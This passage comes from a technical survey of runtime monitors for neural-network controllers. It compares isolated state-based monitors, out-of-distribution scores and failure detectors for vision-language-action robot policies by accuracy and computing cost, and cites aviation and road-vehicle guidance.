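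Communication between the domains added almost no delay. More than 99% of 10,000 short messages made the round trip in 10 µs or less. The whole cycle, including the neural network, met the 100 ms deadline in all 3,000 measured runs.

### What a check of the machine's state costs and misses

The pendulum check takes thousands of times less computing time than the light image monitor in the Vanderbilt braking tests, which took 2.2 ms on a far more powerful desktop computer. Separating the domains takes more resources and work than running the check. The rover's safe domain needed two of the four cores because it ran a full set of robot software. The researchers had to assign each network and USB port to one domain, and they revised the division several times. They didn't measure the additional power consumption.

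Such a monitor also needs a trustworthy measurement of whatever makes a state dangerous. The pendulum has angle sensors, and the rover has a LiDAR. In the Vanderbilt braking system, the only distance estimate comes from the network the monitor would check, so the car would need a second sensor, such as a radar.

If its measurement is reliable, the monitor can respond to a bad command whether it comes from a software fault, an attack, an unfamiliar input or an ordinary input that the network handles badly. It also avoids alarms on unfamiliar but harmless inputs, such as the speed limit sign that affected the Vanderbilt VAE.

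The main weakness of this kind of monitor is that it covers only the dangers its designers defined. The rover's monitor wouldn't react if the network took a wrong turn at a safe speed, and a similar monitor on a car wouldn't detect a red light. The design also depends on assumptions about the machine. A heavier load or a more slippery floor could lengthen the braking distance beyond the safety zones, and the measured distances wouldn't reveal the problem until it was too late.

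An anomaly detector can warn earlier in some of these cases. If fog makes camera images unreliable, the car could slow down before any obstacle comes close. A state-based monitor would act only when the car is near the limit of what the safe controller can handle, which leaves only drastic responses such as an emergency stop. Even that may not be enough, since some crashes remained in the simulated traffic tests by Terrosi and colleagues.

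Nesti and colleagues note that the monitor could also read the network's output or internal features, and they plan to investigate anomaly detectors as additional triggers. In a system with both, a high anomaly score could lower the speed limit, while the state-based monitor would still be able to stop the machine.

### When the network and its detector stop together

A built-in detector computes its score in the same network as the command, and usually in the same program. If that program crashes, the detector stops too and can't report the failure. A delay in the program also delays the warning.

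Defenders of the single-network design can reply that a timer solves this problem. The network sends a command every period, and if one doesn't arrive in time, the timer triggers the fallback. Nesti and colleagues use essentially this check in their safe domain. The timer needs no second network and almost no computation. The table shows which faults each arrangement can detect.

| Fault | Built-in detector alone | Built-in detector with an isolated timer | Isolated state-based monitor with a timer |
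|---|---|---|---|
| The network's program crashes or is late | No | Yes | Yes |
| An unfamiliar input leads to a wrong command | Often | Often | Once the machine is close to danger |
| A familiar input leads to a wrong command | Sometimes | Sometimes | Once the machine is close to danger |
| An attacker sends false commands and normal scores on time | No | No | Once the machine is close to danger |

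The timer and the fallback both have to run outside the Linux system that the timer monitors, because a crash of that system would stop them if they ran inside it. A single-network design therefore still needs a protected domain or a small second processor, although the program on it can be very simple.

A separate neural monitor doesn't automatically solve the problem either. The Nanyang monitors had their own networks but shared an operating system with the other programs. Such a monitor would have to move to the safe domain to be protected from a Linux crash, and the safe domain may not have enough computing power. The Nanyang encoder took about 230 ms per image, more than twice the rover's 100 ms period, on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, which has four processor cores of the same type as the Zynq chip's. It would probably take even longer with only one or two cores.

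A designer could use a smaller monitor or run the monitor on the Zynq chip's programmable circuits, which the rover didn't use. Nesti and colleagues plan to run larger controller networks on those circuits. The networks they tested were small enough to run on ordinary cores, so the experiments don't show how well the isolation works when a large network and a monitor compete for an accelerator.

A compromise that uses fewer resources is to keep the anomaly detector beside the controller and put only the timer, the state-based monitor and the fallback in the safe domain. A crash on the controller's side then disables the anomaly detector but also triggers the fallback. An attacker could still forge the anomaly score, so that score alone couldn't protect the system against compromised software.

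### What aviation and road-vehicle documents ask for

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, treats input checks and backup systems as separate requirements in the second issue of its guidance on AI. It asks developers to design the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within its operational design domain, the conditions for which they have established its performance. The check should cover the range of each input parameter and the distribution of the inputs. A camera image, for example, could have normal brightness but show a scene unlike any in the training data. The system should also monitor its outputs and its confidence in them.

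These objectives don't specify where the monitor should run. A built-in detector could in principle meet them, but a monitor like the Pisa rover's would not meet the input objective by itself, because it doesn't check whether the network's inputs resemble its training data.

Under the guidance, a developer needs an additional layer of protection only if they can't sufficiently explain the AI component or assure the quality of its training. The need also depends on how much authority the component has and how critical its function is. One accepted option, which closely resembles Simplex, is to monitor the output, disable the AI when necessary and recover with a traditional backup system. EASA says the safety assessment may then require the protective layer to be independent of the AI component. A built-in detector would have difficulty meeting that requirement, even with a good AUROC.

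This second issue, from March 2024, is non-binding guidance. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it describes as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), a trade press report, calls this the first part of a two-stage proposal.

EASA (2026) then proposed a third issue of the guidance in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) still described both the specifications and the third issue as proposals.

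The aircraft standard ASTM F3269 describes run-time assurance, in which a monitor limits the behaviour of a complex function and can hand control to a trusted one, much as in Simplex. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses the safety of AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is agreement on a full international standard.

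## Detectors that reuse the network's own features (aircraft landing, 2026)

A feature-reading detector scores features the controller has already computed, so it doesn't need a second image network. Dario and colleagues tested one on a network that finds runways for landing aircraft and compared it with two monitors that don't use the network. On ordinary images, the detector's alarms were right nearly twice as often as the monitors' alarms, but it missed most of the errors caused by image noise. The simplest detectors of this kind take almost no computing time. They also miss anomalies that the controller's features don't capture, and the remedies proposed so far only partly solve that problem.

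### Finding the runway

In a vision-based landing system, a network locates the runway in the camera image, and software then computes the aircraft's position from that location. The camera often sees the runway from several kilometres away, when it may be less than ten pixels wide. At that distance, an error of more than two pixels can shift the computed position by hundreds of metres, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026).

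Dario and colleagues studied the first step, drawing a box around the runway. They used YOLOv5-n, a small object detector. They kept the 64% of 12,212 synthetic images that showed the runway from within a defined approach path, and trained the network on 6,410 of those. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. One missed runway or one wrong box made the whole image an error.

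The researchers sort monitors by what they check. An operational design domain monitor checks whether the system is working under the conditions it was designed for, here by comparing the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the approach path. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the image resembles the training images, here by its brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks for signs that the network has mishandled the image. This class includes every detector that reads the network's features or outputs, including many that their inventors call out-of-distribution detectors.

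The out-of-model-scope monitor in the test was a range check. During set-up, software collects the last-layer values for all correct detections in the training images, sorts them into groups, and records the lowest and highest value of each feature in each group. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection whose features don't fit within the ranges of any group.

### Fewer false alarms, but many missed errors

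Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The table gives shares of all images, except in the last column.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Network features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
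| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of its rejections would be correct. The two monitors that don't use the network barely exceeded this, whereas the feature monitor reached 38%. Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, which the researchers take as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But they rejected 41% of all images, and the network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. The feature monitor alone rejected only 11% of images, and the network was wrong on 18.1% of those it accepted. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for a safety-critical system.

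They then corrupted the test images with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The feature monitor caught only 6% of these errors but rejected 46% of the correct results. The image-property monitor rejected every image, much as it had with mild noise.

The feature monitor probably missed so many errors because it checks only the boxes that the network draws. If the network fails to detect the runway, it may not draw a box. The precision and recall reported for the uncorrupted images imply that the network drew no box in nearly half or more of the images it got wrong. A runway should be in view during an aircraft's final approach, so the software could treat a missing box as an alarm without extra computation.

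Dario and colleagues report no run times for the network or the monitors. They tested only this range check on the network's features. They classify the three better-known scores described next but don't test them.

### Energy, distance and neighbours

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. This conversion discards their overall size. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.9995, and so do logits of 5, −3 and −4. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, retain this information by computing the energy

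E = −ln Σ exp(fᵢ),

where fᵢ is the logit of class i. The energy is about −10 in the first case and −5 in the second, and a higher energy suggests an unfamiliar image. In a real example, a network gave a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the softmax probability let through 51% of unfamiliar ones on average, and the energy 33%.

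The energy score is useful only for networks with several classes. A steering network with one continuous output has no logits to add up. The runway detector has only one class, so the sum has a single term, and a threshold on the energy would do much the same as a threshold on the network's ordinary confidence.

The Mahalanobis distance is computed from the features f before the output layer. It is the smallest value of (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) over all classes, where μ is the class mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it caught 55% of unfamiliar images, compared with 32% for the softmax probability.

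Two additions raised the figure to 96%. One combines scores from several layers. The other changes the image slightly to reduce its distance and then scores it again, which requires a backward pass through the network and a second forward pass. Lee and colleagues repeat this for each layer they score, so the best version of the method requires substantial extra computation.

Both the class means and the covariance matrix assume that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that real features failed a statistical test of this assumption. They store the features of the training images instead. For a new image, the software scales the feature vector to length 1, giving z = f/‖f‖, and computes its distance to every stored vector zᵢ. The score is the k-th smallest distance,

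rₖ = the k-th smallest value of ‖z − zᵢ‖,

with k = 50 in their tests on small photographs. The scaling is essential, because familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors and can therefore lie far apart. Without it, the share of unfamiliar images that got through was 61 percentage points higher.

### Counting the cost

For a network with 512 features and 10 classes, calculating the Mahalanobis distance directly means multiplying by the 512-by-512 matrix Σ⁻¹ once for each class, which takes about 2.6 million multiply-adds. The detector can instead transform the features once, with a matrix A chosen so that AᵀA = Σ⁻¹, and then measure ordinary distances to the ten transformed class means. This takes 512 × 512 + 10 × 512, or about 267,000 multiply-adds. With 50,000 training images, the neighbour score takes 50,000 × 512, or 25.6 million.

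The table compares these figures with the cost of a second image network. ResNet-50 is a widely used image classifier with 25.5 million parameters.

| Addition to the controller | Multiply-adds per image | Memory at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | almost none | none |
| Mahalanobis distance | 267,000 | 1.1 MB |
| 500 stored neighbours | 256,000 | 1 MB |
| 50,000 stored neighbours | 25.6 million | 102 MB |
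| A second DAVE-2 | about 27 million | 1 MB |
| A second ResNet-50 | about 4 billion | 102 MB |

Each of these scores adds less than 1% to ResNet-50's computation. But for DAVE-2, a small steering network, searching 50,000 neighbours would take about as much arithmetic as running the network again and about a hundred times the memory. Such a controller needs either a small sample of stored images or a Mahalanobis distance.

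Sun and colleagues measured running times on a harder task with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features. The AUROC values are averages over several sets of unfamiliar images.

| Score | AUROC, 10 classes | AUROC, 1,000 classes | Time per image, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.909 | 0.820 | 7.04 ms |
| Energy | 0.931 | 0.862 | 7.04 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.865 | 0.555 | 35.83 ms |
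| Neighbours, all training images | 0.946 | 0.844 | 10.31 ms |
| Neighbours, 1% of images | not given | 0.846 | 7.04 ms |

These times include the network itself, so the energy score and the small neighbour search added nothing measurable. The Mahalanobis distance was the slowest by far, possibly because the software multiplied by the full matrix for each of the 1,000 classes. That would take about 4 billion multiply-adds, while transforming the features once would take about 6 million. The full neighbour search also needs about 8 GB for its stored features, which is all the memory on a Jetson Orin Nano. A search that kept only 1% of the images detected anomalies just as well.

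The ranking of the scores varies between tests. On the 10-class task, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.986 for one set of unfamiliar images and 0.696 for another. In the tests by Khanna and colleagues, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance was the better method in most comparisons. A designer would therefore have to test the scores on the actual controller.

### When a strange image produces familiar features

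All these scores can fail because of feature collapse, the loss of information that the network's task doesn't require. A steering network might rely only on the edges of the lane. If a sofa is in the lane but doesn't hide the edges, the features may be almost the same as for an empty lane, and no score computed from them can reveal the sofa. According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), feature collapse makes detection from a network's high-level features impossible.

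In practice the collapse is often partial. *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that in an ordinary classifier, the features of familiar images were on average 2.31 from their class means, while those of unfamiliar images were 3.08 away. After training designed to separate the two groups, the average distances were 1.47 and 6.18.

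A more general remedy is to make the network preserve distances. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂, the features h should satisfy

L₁ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖,

with L₁ above zero. The lower limit prevents different images from ending up with the same features, and the upper limit prevents a tiny change in the image from causing a large change in the features. No network that reduces 150,000 pixel values to 512 features can meet the lower limit for every conceivable image, so methods based on this condition can only approximate it.

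Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) replaces the softmax output with distances to class prototypes, much like the rejection output of the Vanderbilt deep-RBF network. During training, it also penalises the network if its output changes too little or too much when the image changes slightly. This penalty slows training because each step has to compute how the gradients themselves change. In operation, DUQ needs only one forward pass. It normally has a separate matrix for each class, so the output layer needs about 2.6 million multiply-adds with 10 classes, 512 features and prototypes of length 512.

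The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how far each layer can stretch distances. After each training step, software rescales a weight matrix W by

W ← W · min(1, c/σ),

where σ is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector and c is the chosen limit. The method relies on residual blocks, which add their result g(u) to their input u. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most c, and c is below 1, the block can shrink a distance to no less than 1 − c times its original length. With c = 0.5, eight blocks in a row could still shrink it to 0.4%.

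SNGP then replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with the distance from the training data. *probly* (2026), a software benchmark, approximates the process with 1,024 random features. With 512 network features, 10 classes and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, this layer needs about 1.6 million multiply-adds and 6.3 MB of memory.

The benchmark draws 100 samples per prediction, but only from the output layer, so the image passes through the rest of the network once. The rescaling adds no computation at run time because the weights are fixed after training.

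### Evidence for and against preserving distances

SNGP does well in several recent papers. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) concludes that SNGP detects unfamiliar inputs about as well as an ensemble of networks, with close to the computation of a single pass. In *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026), SNGP was appropriately less certain about unfamiliar medical images than an ordinary network or Monte Carlo dropout.

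The rescaling does seem to preserve distances. In a test of eight uncertainty methods in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), it improved a measure of local distance preservation for all eight. A different way of restraining the weights had no such effect. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a paper on SNGP, points out that the output layer alone isn't enough, because it receives features that may already have collapsed. In *Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes* (2025), for example, a ResNet-18 with a Gaussian process output failed to separate familiar from unfamiliar photographs.

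The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the method's description suggests. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) notes, for its own output layers, that spectral normalisation enforces only the upper limit on distances. In SNGP, the lower limit depends on residual blocks with c below 1, and the *probly* benchmark sets c to 6. DAVE-2 has no residual blocks, so rescaling its layers would not prevent collapse. DUQ and SNGP also require the designer to retrain the controller, so they lose a main advantage of detectors that read a network's existing features.

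Training that makes classes more compact can also harm detection. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, added a loss that pulls each class's features towards their centre. Classification accuracy improved, but the average AUROC of a Mahalanobis-based detector fell from 0.948 to 0.937. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, raised the AUROC of their neighbour score from 0.946 to 0.979 with training that both makes classes compact and pushes them apart. Ray trained the detector on real examples of one of the test anomalies, so its lead over other methods means little, but both versions compared here had that advantage.

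A remedy that takes less computation is to read earlier layers as well, since they have discarded less information. Ray combines 128 features from an early stage with 512 from the last one. This increases the computation for the Mahalanobis distance to about 416,000 multiply-adds and needs no change to the controller. None of these studies tested a steering or landing network.

### A small recurrent network that reads five layers

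*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks how features change from layer to layer. The monitor reads features at five points in a trained ResNet-50 and summarises each set in 112 numbers, which describe the features' frequencies, their patterns at several scales, and simple statistics such as the mean and variance. A small recurrent network processes the five summaries in order and estimates the probability that the classifier is wrong.

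The test used natural errors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Three training runs with different random starting values gave AUROCs of 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, an average of 0.790, but the second run's monitor was no better than chance. With the smaller ResNet-18, the AUROC was only 0.519.

The comparison with other methods is doubtful because the softmax probability scored only 0.505 and the energy 0.529, and a classifier's confidence usually identifies its errors much better than that. The monitor was also trained on errors from the validation set, and the paper mentions no separate test images. If the same images were used for training and testing, the good results may partly reflect memorisation.

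The evidence for the underlying idea is also thin. The frequency content changed between layers by an average of 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for correct ones. Given the spread of the values, ranking answers by this change would place a wrong answer above a correct one only about 54% of the time. Removing the main frequency analysis raised the first run's AUROC from 0.909 to 0.958, though Arunan J cautions that the two versions trained for different lengths of time.

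The monitor takes 15 ms per image, 13 ms for the summaries and 2 ms for the recurrent network and its output. Its 1.3 million parameters occupy 5.2 MB, about 5% of what ResNet-50 needs. Having few parameters doesn't guarantee a short running time, however, as 15 ms would be 30% of a 50 ms control period. The paper mentions training on an Apple M1 processor but doesn't say whether the 15 ms was measured on it. The light SVDD monitor from Vanderbilt, which is a complete second network, took 2.2 ms on a desktop computer.

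### Checking that the necessary features are present

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues' monitor checks whether the features that a landing network needs are present, rather than whether the features are unusual. The network divides the image into 256 patches, describes each with 384 numbers, and estimates the positions of the runway's four corners. The researchers decomposed the patch descriptions into 512 recurring directions, some of which respond to runway markings or edges and others to the style of the image source.

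For each new image, the monitor expresses a summary of the patches as a combination of eight directions. It then adds up positive weights for the directions present and raises an alarm if the total is low. With only 34 of the 512 directions, it reached an AUROC of 0.96. If each of the eight steps in the decomposition compares the summary with every direction, the decomposition takes about 1.6 million multiply-adds. Valentin and colleagues report no run times.

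The test was fairly easy because the anomalous images were crops of the same pictures with all four runway corners outside the frame, and the monitor had been trained on examples of such crops. The result shows that the features indicate whether a runway is in view, but it doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a corner estimate that is off by ten pixels.

### One network or two

A controller with an energy score or a Mahalanobis distance needs barely more computing resources than the controller alone, but a large store of neighbours or the recurrent monitor can need as much as a second network. The detector is a separate part that a designer can add to a finished controller or replace later. But retraining the controller changes its features, so the designer has to recompute the means, the stored examples and the threshold each time.

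A detector that reuses the network's features fails when the network fails and shares its blind spots. Small detectors that read the features of large robot policies have the same weakness.

A check based on outside knowledge can cover part of this gap without another image network. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses the known shape of the runway. The network estimates the positions of the runway's four corners and its uncertainty about each. That uncertainty can be far too low on unfamiliar images, so the software also searches for the aircraft position and attitude that best fit all four corners. It rejects the result if even the best fit leaves large differences.

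The four corners provide eight coordinates, and position and attitude have six unknowns, which leaves two coordinates for the check. When the researchers shifted the far end of the runway by 184 m in the network's estimates, the faulty results were easy to tell from normal ones. The networks ran at 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop, though the paper gives no separate time for the check. The check misses errors that move all the corners together as if the aircraft were somewhere else, because the corners still fit a possible position.

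## Monitoring large robot policies (2026)

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large controller network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Roboticists call such a controller a policy. Developers usually start with a network trained on internet images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. Each time a VLA runs, it typically computes a chunk of several movements, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the VLA runs again.

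π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, has 3.6 billion parameters, about 14,000 times as many as DAVE-2. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, measured 77 ms per run on an RTX 5090, a high-end desktop graphics card, and about 7.1 GB of memory (they print megabytes, evidently a slip). On a Jetson Orin Nano with 8 GB, that would leave almost no room for anything else.

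Most monitors are small compared with a network of this size. Adding a second copy of DAVE-2 doubles the computation of the first, but a monitor with 40 million parameters, 160 times the size of DAVE-2, adds only about 1% to π0.5's parameters. A detector that reads the policy's own features takes even less computation, but it gets new features only when the policy runs. If a robot carries out 50 movements at ten per second between runs, the detector can't respond to anything that happens during those 5 s.

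### Failed tasks and unfamiliar scenes

Most monitors for vision-language-action models (VLAs) predict whether the robot will fail its task rather than detect anomalous inputs. Because a robot can also fail in a familiar scene, Seligmann and colleagues combine a detector for unfamiliar scenes with one for erratic plans. Neither detector needs recorded failures, which are expensive and can be dangerous to collect.

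The scene detector computes the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's last-layer features and those of its training data. Many VLAs, including π0.5, start each run from random numbers and refine them step by step into movements, so the features vary between runs even when the image is the same. The detector removes this variation by using the same random numbers for every score. It also uses a separate mean and covariance matrix for each position in the chunk, which worked better than sharing one pair across all positions.

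The plan detector measures how far consecutive chunks disagree where they overlap. They overlap when the robot carries out only the first part of a chunk, because the unused part covers the same moments as the beginning of the next one. A single change of plan can be harmless, so the detector smooths the disagreement over time and responds only if it persists. The detector doesn't work on a robot that carries out every chunk to the end, because those chunks don't overlap.

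In tests on six real tasks, the plan detector did well when the robot made jerky movements, and the scene detector tended to do better when the robot kept retrying the same action. Using both and raising an alarm when either one does is safer if a designer doesn't know which failures to expect, but it isn't always the most accurate option. With π0.5 on a kitchen task, the area under the precision–recall curve (1 is perfect) was 0.99 for the plan detector, 0.62 for the scene detector and 0.74 for the combination.

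Together, the two detectors increased the time for a run of π0.5 from 77 to 78 ms. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that both can miss failures in which the features and movements stay consistent, such as when the robot confidently stops too early or doesn't follow the instruction.

### Estimating how much of the task remains

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, built a simpler feature-reading detector, which estimates how much of the task is left. During training, every step of a successful demonstration gets the label

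ζ = 1 − t/T,

where t is the number of steps so far and T the length of the demonstration. The label falls evenly from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The probe is a weighted sum of the features in one layer of π0.5, with about 2,000 weights, and ordinary linear regression finds the weights that best reproduce the labels.

In operation, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the value that a typical successful run would have at that time:

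s = estimate − (1 − t/μ),

where μ is the average length of the successful demonstrations. Suppose μ is 200 steps. After 150 steps, a quarter of the task should remain. If the probe's estimate is 0.6, the score is 0.35, which means that the robot is well behind schedule. The monitor raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold. Being ahead of schedule never triggers one.

The researchers used 300 demonstrations of six simulated tasks, 80% to train the probe and the rest to set the threshold. They tested the monitor on 600 runs of π0.5, half of which had failed. They compared it with versions of SAFE, a 2025 design that trains a small network on the policy's features from successful and failed runs, and with Robometer, a separate 4-billion-parameter model that estimates progress from video. The table gives detection rates when 5% of successful runs trigger a false alarm.

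| Monitor | AUROC for whole runs | Failures detected by halfway | Failures detected by the end | Average time of alarm (share of run) | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 19% | 64% | 60% | 0.026 ms |
| SAFE, recurrent version | 0.923 | 37% | 72% | 53% | 0.18 ms |
| SAFE, simple version | 0.930 | 8% | 77% | 75% | 0.12 ms |
| Robometer as released | 0.779 | 8% | 33% | 67% | 550 ms |
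| Robometer with further training | 0.922 | 34% | 72% | 56% | 550 ms |

The probe comes close to its rivals without any failed runs in its training data. All the running times are for an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. The differences among the three feature-reading detectors are far too small to matter when the policy itself takes tens of milliseconds. The detection rates matter more. The probe missed 36% of the failures and caught none in the first quarter of a run. The alarm times are given as shares of the whole run, so they don't show how many alarms came early enough to prevent the failure.

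The score s also rises with time by itself. Even if the probe always gave an estimate of 0.5, s would grow with every step, and the monitor would be just a timer. Failed runs often last until the time limit while successful ones end sooner, so a timer might separate them fairly well, but the researchers didn't include one in the comparison. The features probably do contribute, because a probe trained on Robometer's features and scored in the same way reached an AUROC of only 0.61.

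The policy's training on robot movements also seems to help. In this comparison, a probe on π0.5's features reached 0.93, while one on PaliGemma, the image-and-text network that π0.5 was built from, reached 0.88.

On a real robot arm, results varied widely by task. In 20 runs per task, the AUROC for telling failed moments from normal ones was 0.87 for stacking blocks but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans take up so little of the image that the policy's features may hardly change. If so, a detector that relies on those features would miss the spill, as it would miss anomalies lost to feature collapse.

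The probe's reported average over the six tasks is 0.78, the highest of any monitor tested, but the six listed values average 0.72. That is lower than the 0.76 for logpZO, a novelty detector that also learned only from successful runs. The probe has a clearer advantage on tasks missing from its training data, where it averaged 0.81 and logpZO 0.69.

### Learning from recorded failures

A designer who has recordings of failed runs can train a detector on them, but most of a failed run usually looks normal. A robot that drops a carrot beside the bowl may have reached for it and gripped it correctly. SAFE labels every step of such a run as a failure, including the correct ones.

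Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, avoid this with a loss that compares only the highest scores of two runs. For a failed run f and a successful run g, it is

max(0, m − max s_f + max s_g),

where s_f and s_g are the detector's scores at each step and m is a margin. With m = 1 and peak scores of 0.7 for the failed run and 0.2 for the successful one, the loss is 0.5. Training reduces it by raising the first peak or lowering the second, so the detector has to find for itself which moment of the failed run was suspicious. A second loss looks for the sharpest rise in the score during a failed run and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. The detector is a small recurrent network that reads the policy's action features.

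Park and colleagues compared it with several novelty detectors, including random network distillation (RND). RND trains one network to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. Their outputs are similar for inputs like the training data but differ for unfamiliar ones, so the size of the difference serves as the novelty score.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. Random guessing would score 50%. OpenVLA and π0 are VLAs that carried out simulated household tasks.

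| Detector | OpenVLA, known tasks | OpenVLA, new tasks | π0, known tasks | π0, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | 85.2% | 83.4% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| SAFE, simple version | 82.3% | 77.5% | 87.0% | 80.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.8% | 63.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 67.0% | 51.3% | 78.8% | 63.4% |
| RND | 52.6% | 50.9% | 70.6% | 52.0% |

Park and colleagues fitted each novelty detector once to successful runs and once to the same recorded failures, and used the difference between the two scores. On new tasks, RND was still close to chance with both VLAs, and the Mahalanobis distance was close to chance with OpenVLA, partly because a new task produces unfamiliar inputs whether or not the robot succeeds.

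RND's weak result on known tasks may be partly due to this set-up. In the progress-probe tests, a version of RND that used camera images and was trained only on successful runs had an AUROC of 0.874 on known tasks. Its AUROC fell to 0.661 on new tasks, so RND did worse on new tasks than on known ones in both studies.

The Hide-and-Seek detector's alarms came before the failures by an average of 2 to 8% of the run's length. GPT-5.2 marked the moment of failure in each video, and human raters agreed with 91% of a sample of its judgements. But an alarm that went off by chance early in a failed run would also count as a timely detection. Park and colleagues set their thresholds to allow false alarms in 15 to 25% of successful runs.

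Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use the time of failure to train a recurrent detector only on the part of each failed run before the failure. Training on later steps would teach it to recognise runs that have already failed rather than runs that are about to fail. Another AI model, Gemini, labelled the videos for about one cent per failed run, but someone still has to record the failures.

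Each detector's score reflects how many failures it caught in time at false-alarm rates of up to 40%. A perfect detector would score 100, and random alarms would score about 20 or less. In one setting, the Mahalanobis distance scored highest on known tasks, at 71.2. When the test tasks required a skill missing from training, its score fell to 15.9. The recurrent detector scored 39.0 on those tasks and SAFE 30.1, so even the best of the three missed most failures.

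The Mahalanobis distance also needs more memory with a policy this large. The researchers read 6,144 features at each step, so each covariance matrix takes up 151 MB, and the detector needs two, one for successful runs and one for failures, for a total of 302 MB. The recurrent detector takes up 26.5 MB and runs in 0.12 ms, compared with 54 ms for a run of GR00T, the VLA it monitors. Storing all the training features and searching them for the nearest ones required 3 GB and took 13 ms on the GPU, or 369 ms on the CPU.

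The usual calibration method limits only false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues instead accept a threshold only if a statistical test on recorded runs supports both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of timely detection. The method gives no threshold if none passes, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test settings, depending on the target. On known tasks, the accepted thresholds met both targets every time. On new tasks, they met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86% of cases, while two usual methods met it in at most 21%. Part of that lead may come from leaving out the hardest settings.

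The two limits also give a lower bound on the share of alarms that are right. If a share q of all runs fail, the detector catches at least a share β of them in time, and it raises false alarms in at most a share α of the successful runs, then the bound is

qβ / (qβ + (1 − q)α).

If a monitor catches at least 60% of failed runs (β) and raises a false alarm on at most 20% of successful runs (α), at least 67% of its alarms are correct when 40% of runs fail. When only 5% of runs fail, that lower bound drops to 14%.

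### A monitor that works while the robot moves

The monitor in *VLA-Corrector* covers the gap between two runs of the policy. It passes each new camera image through the policy's vision encoder, the part that turns an image into features. A separate network with about 40 million parameters takes the features of one image and the robot's movement and predicts how the features will change over the next few steps. The monitor then compares the predicted change with the actual one:

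E = 1 − cos(predicted change, actual change).

E is 0 if the two changes point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The prediction network learned from successful demonstrations, so a high E can mean that the gripper has slipped or that somebody has moved the object.

The monitor raises an alarm only when E stays above a limit for five steps. The limit is the median of the last 15 values of E plus three times their typical deviation from that median. Isolated spikes therefore don't trigger an alarm, but a slow drift might not either, because it could raise the median along with E.

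After an alarm, the robot discards the rest of the chunk and the policy computes a new one. During this run only, the software estimates how the movements being computed would change the image features, and adjusts them so that this change would compensate for the drift.

The timings come from an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics card:

| Step | Average time |
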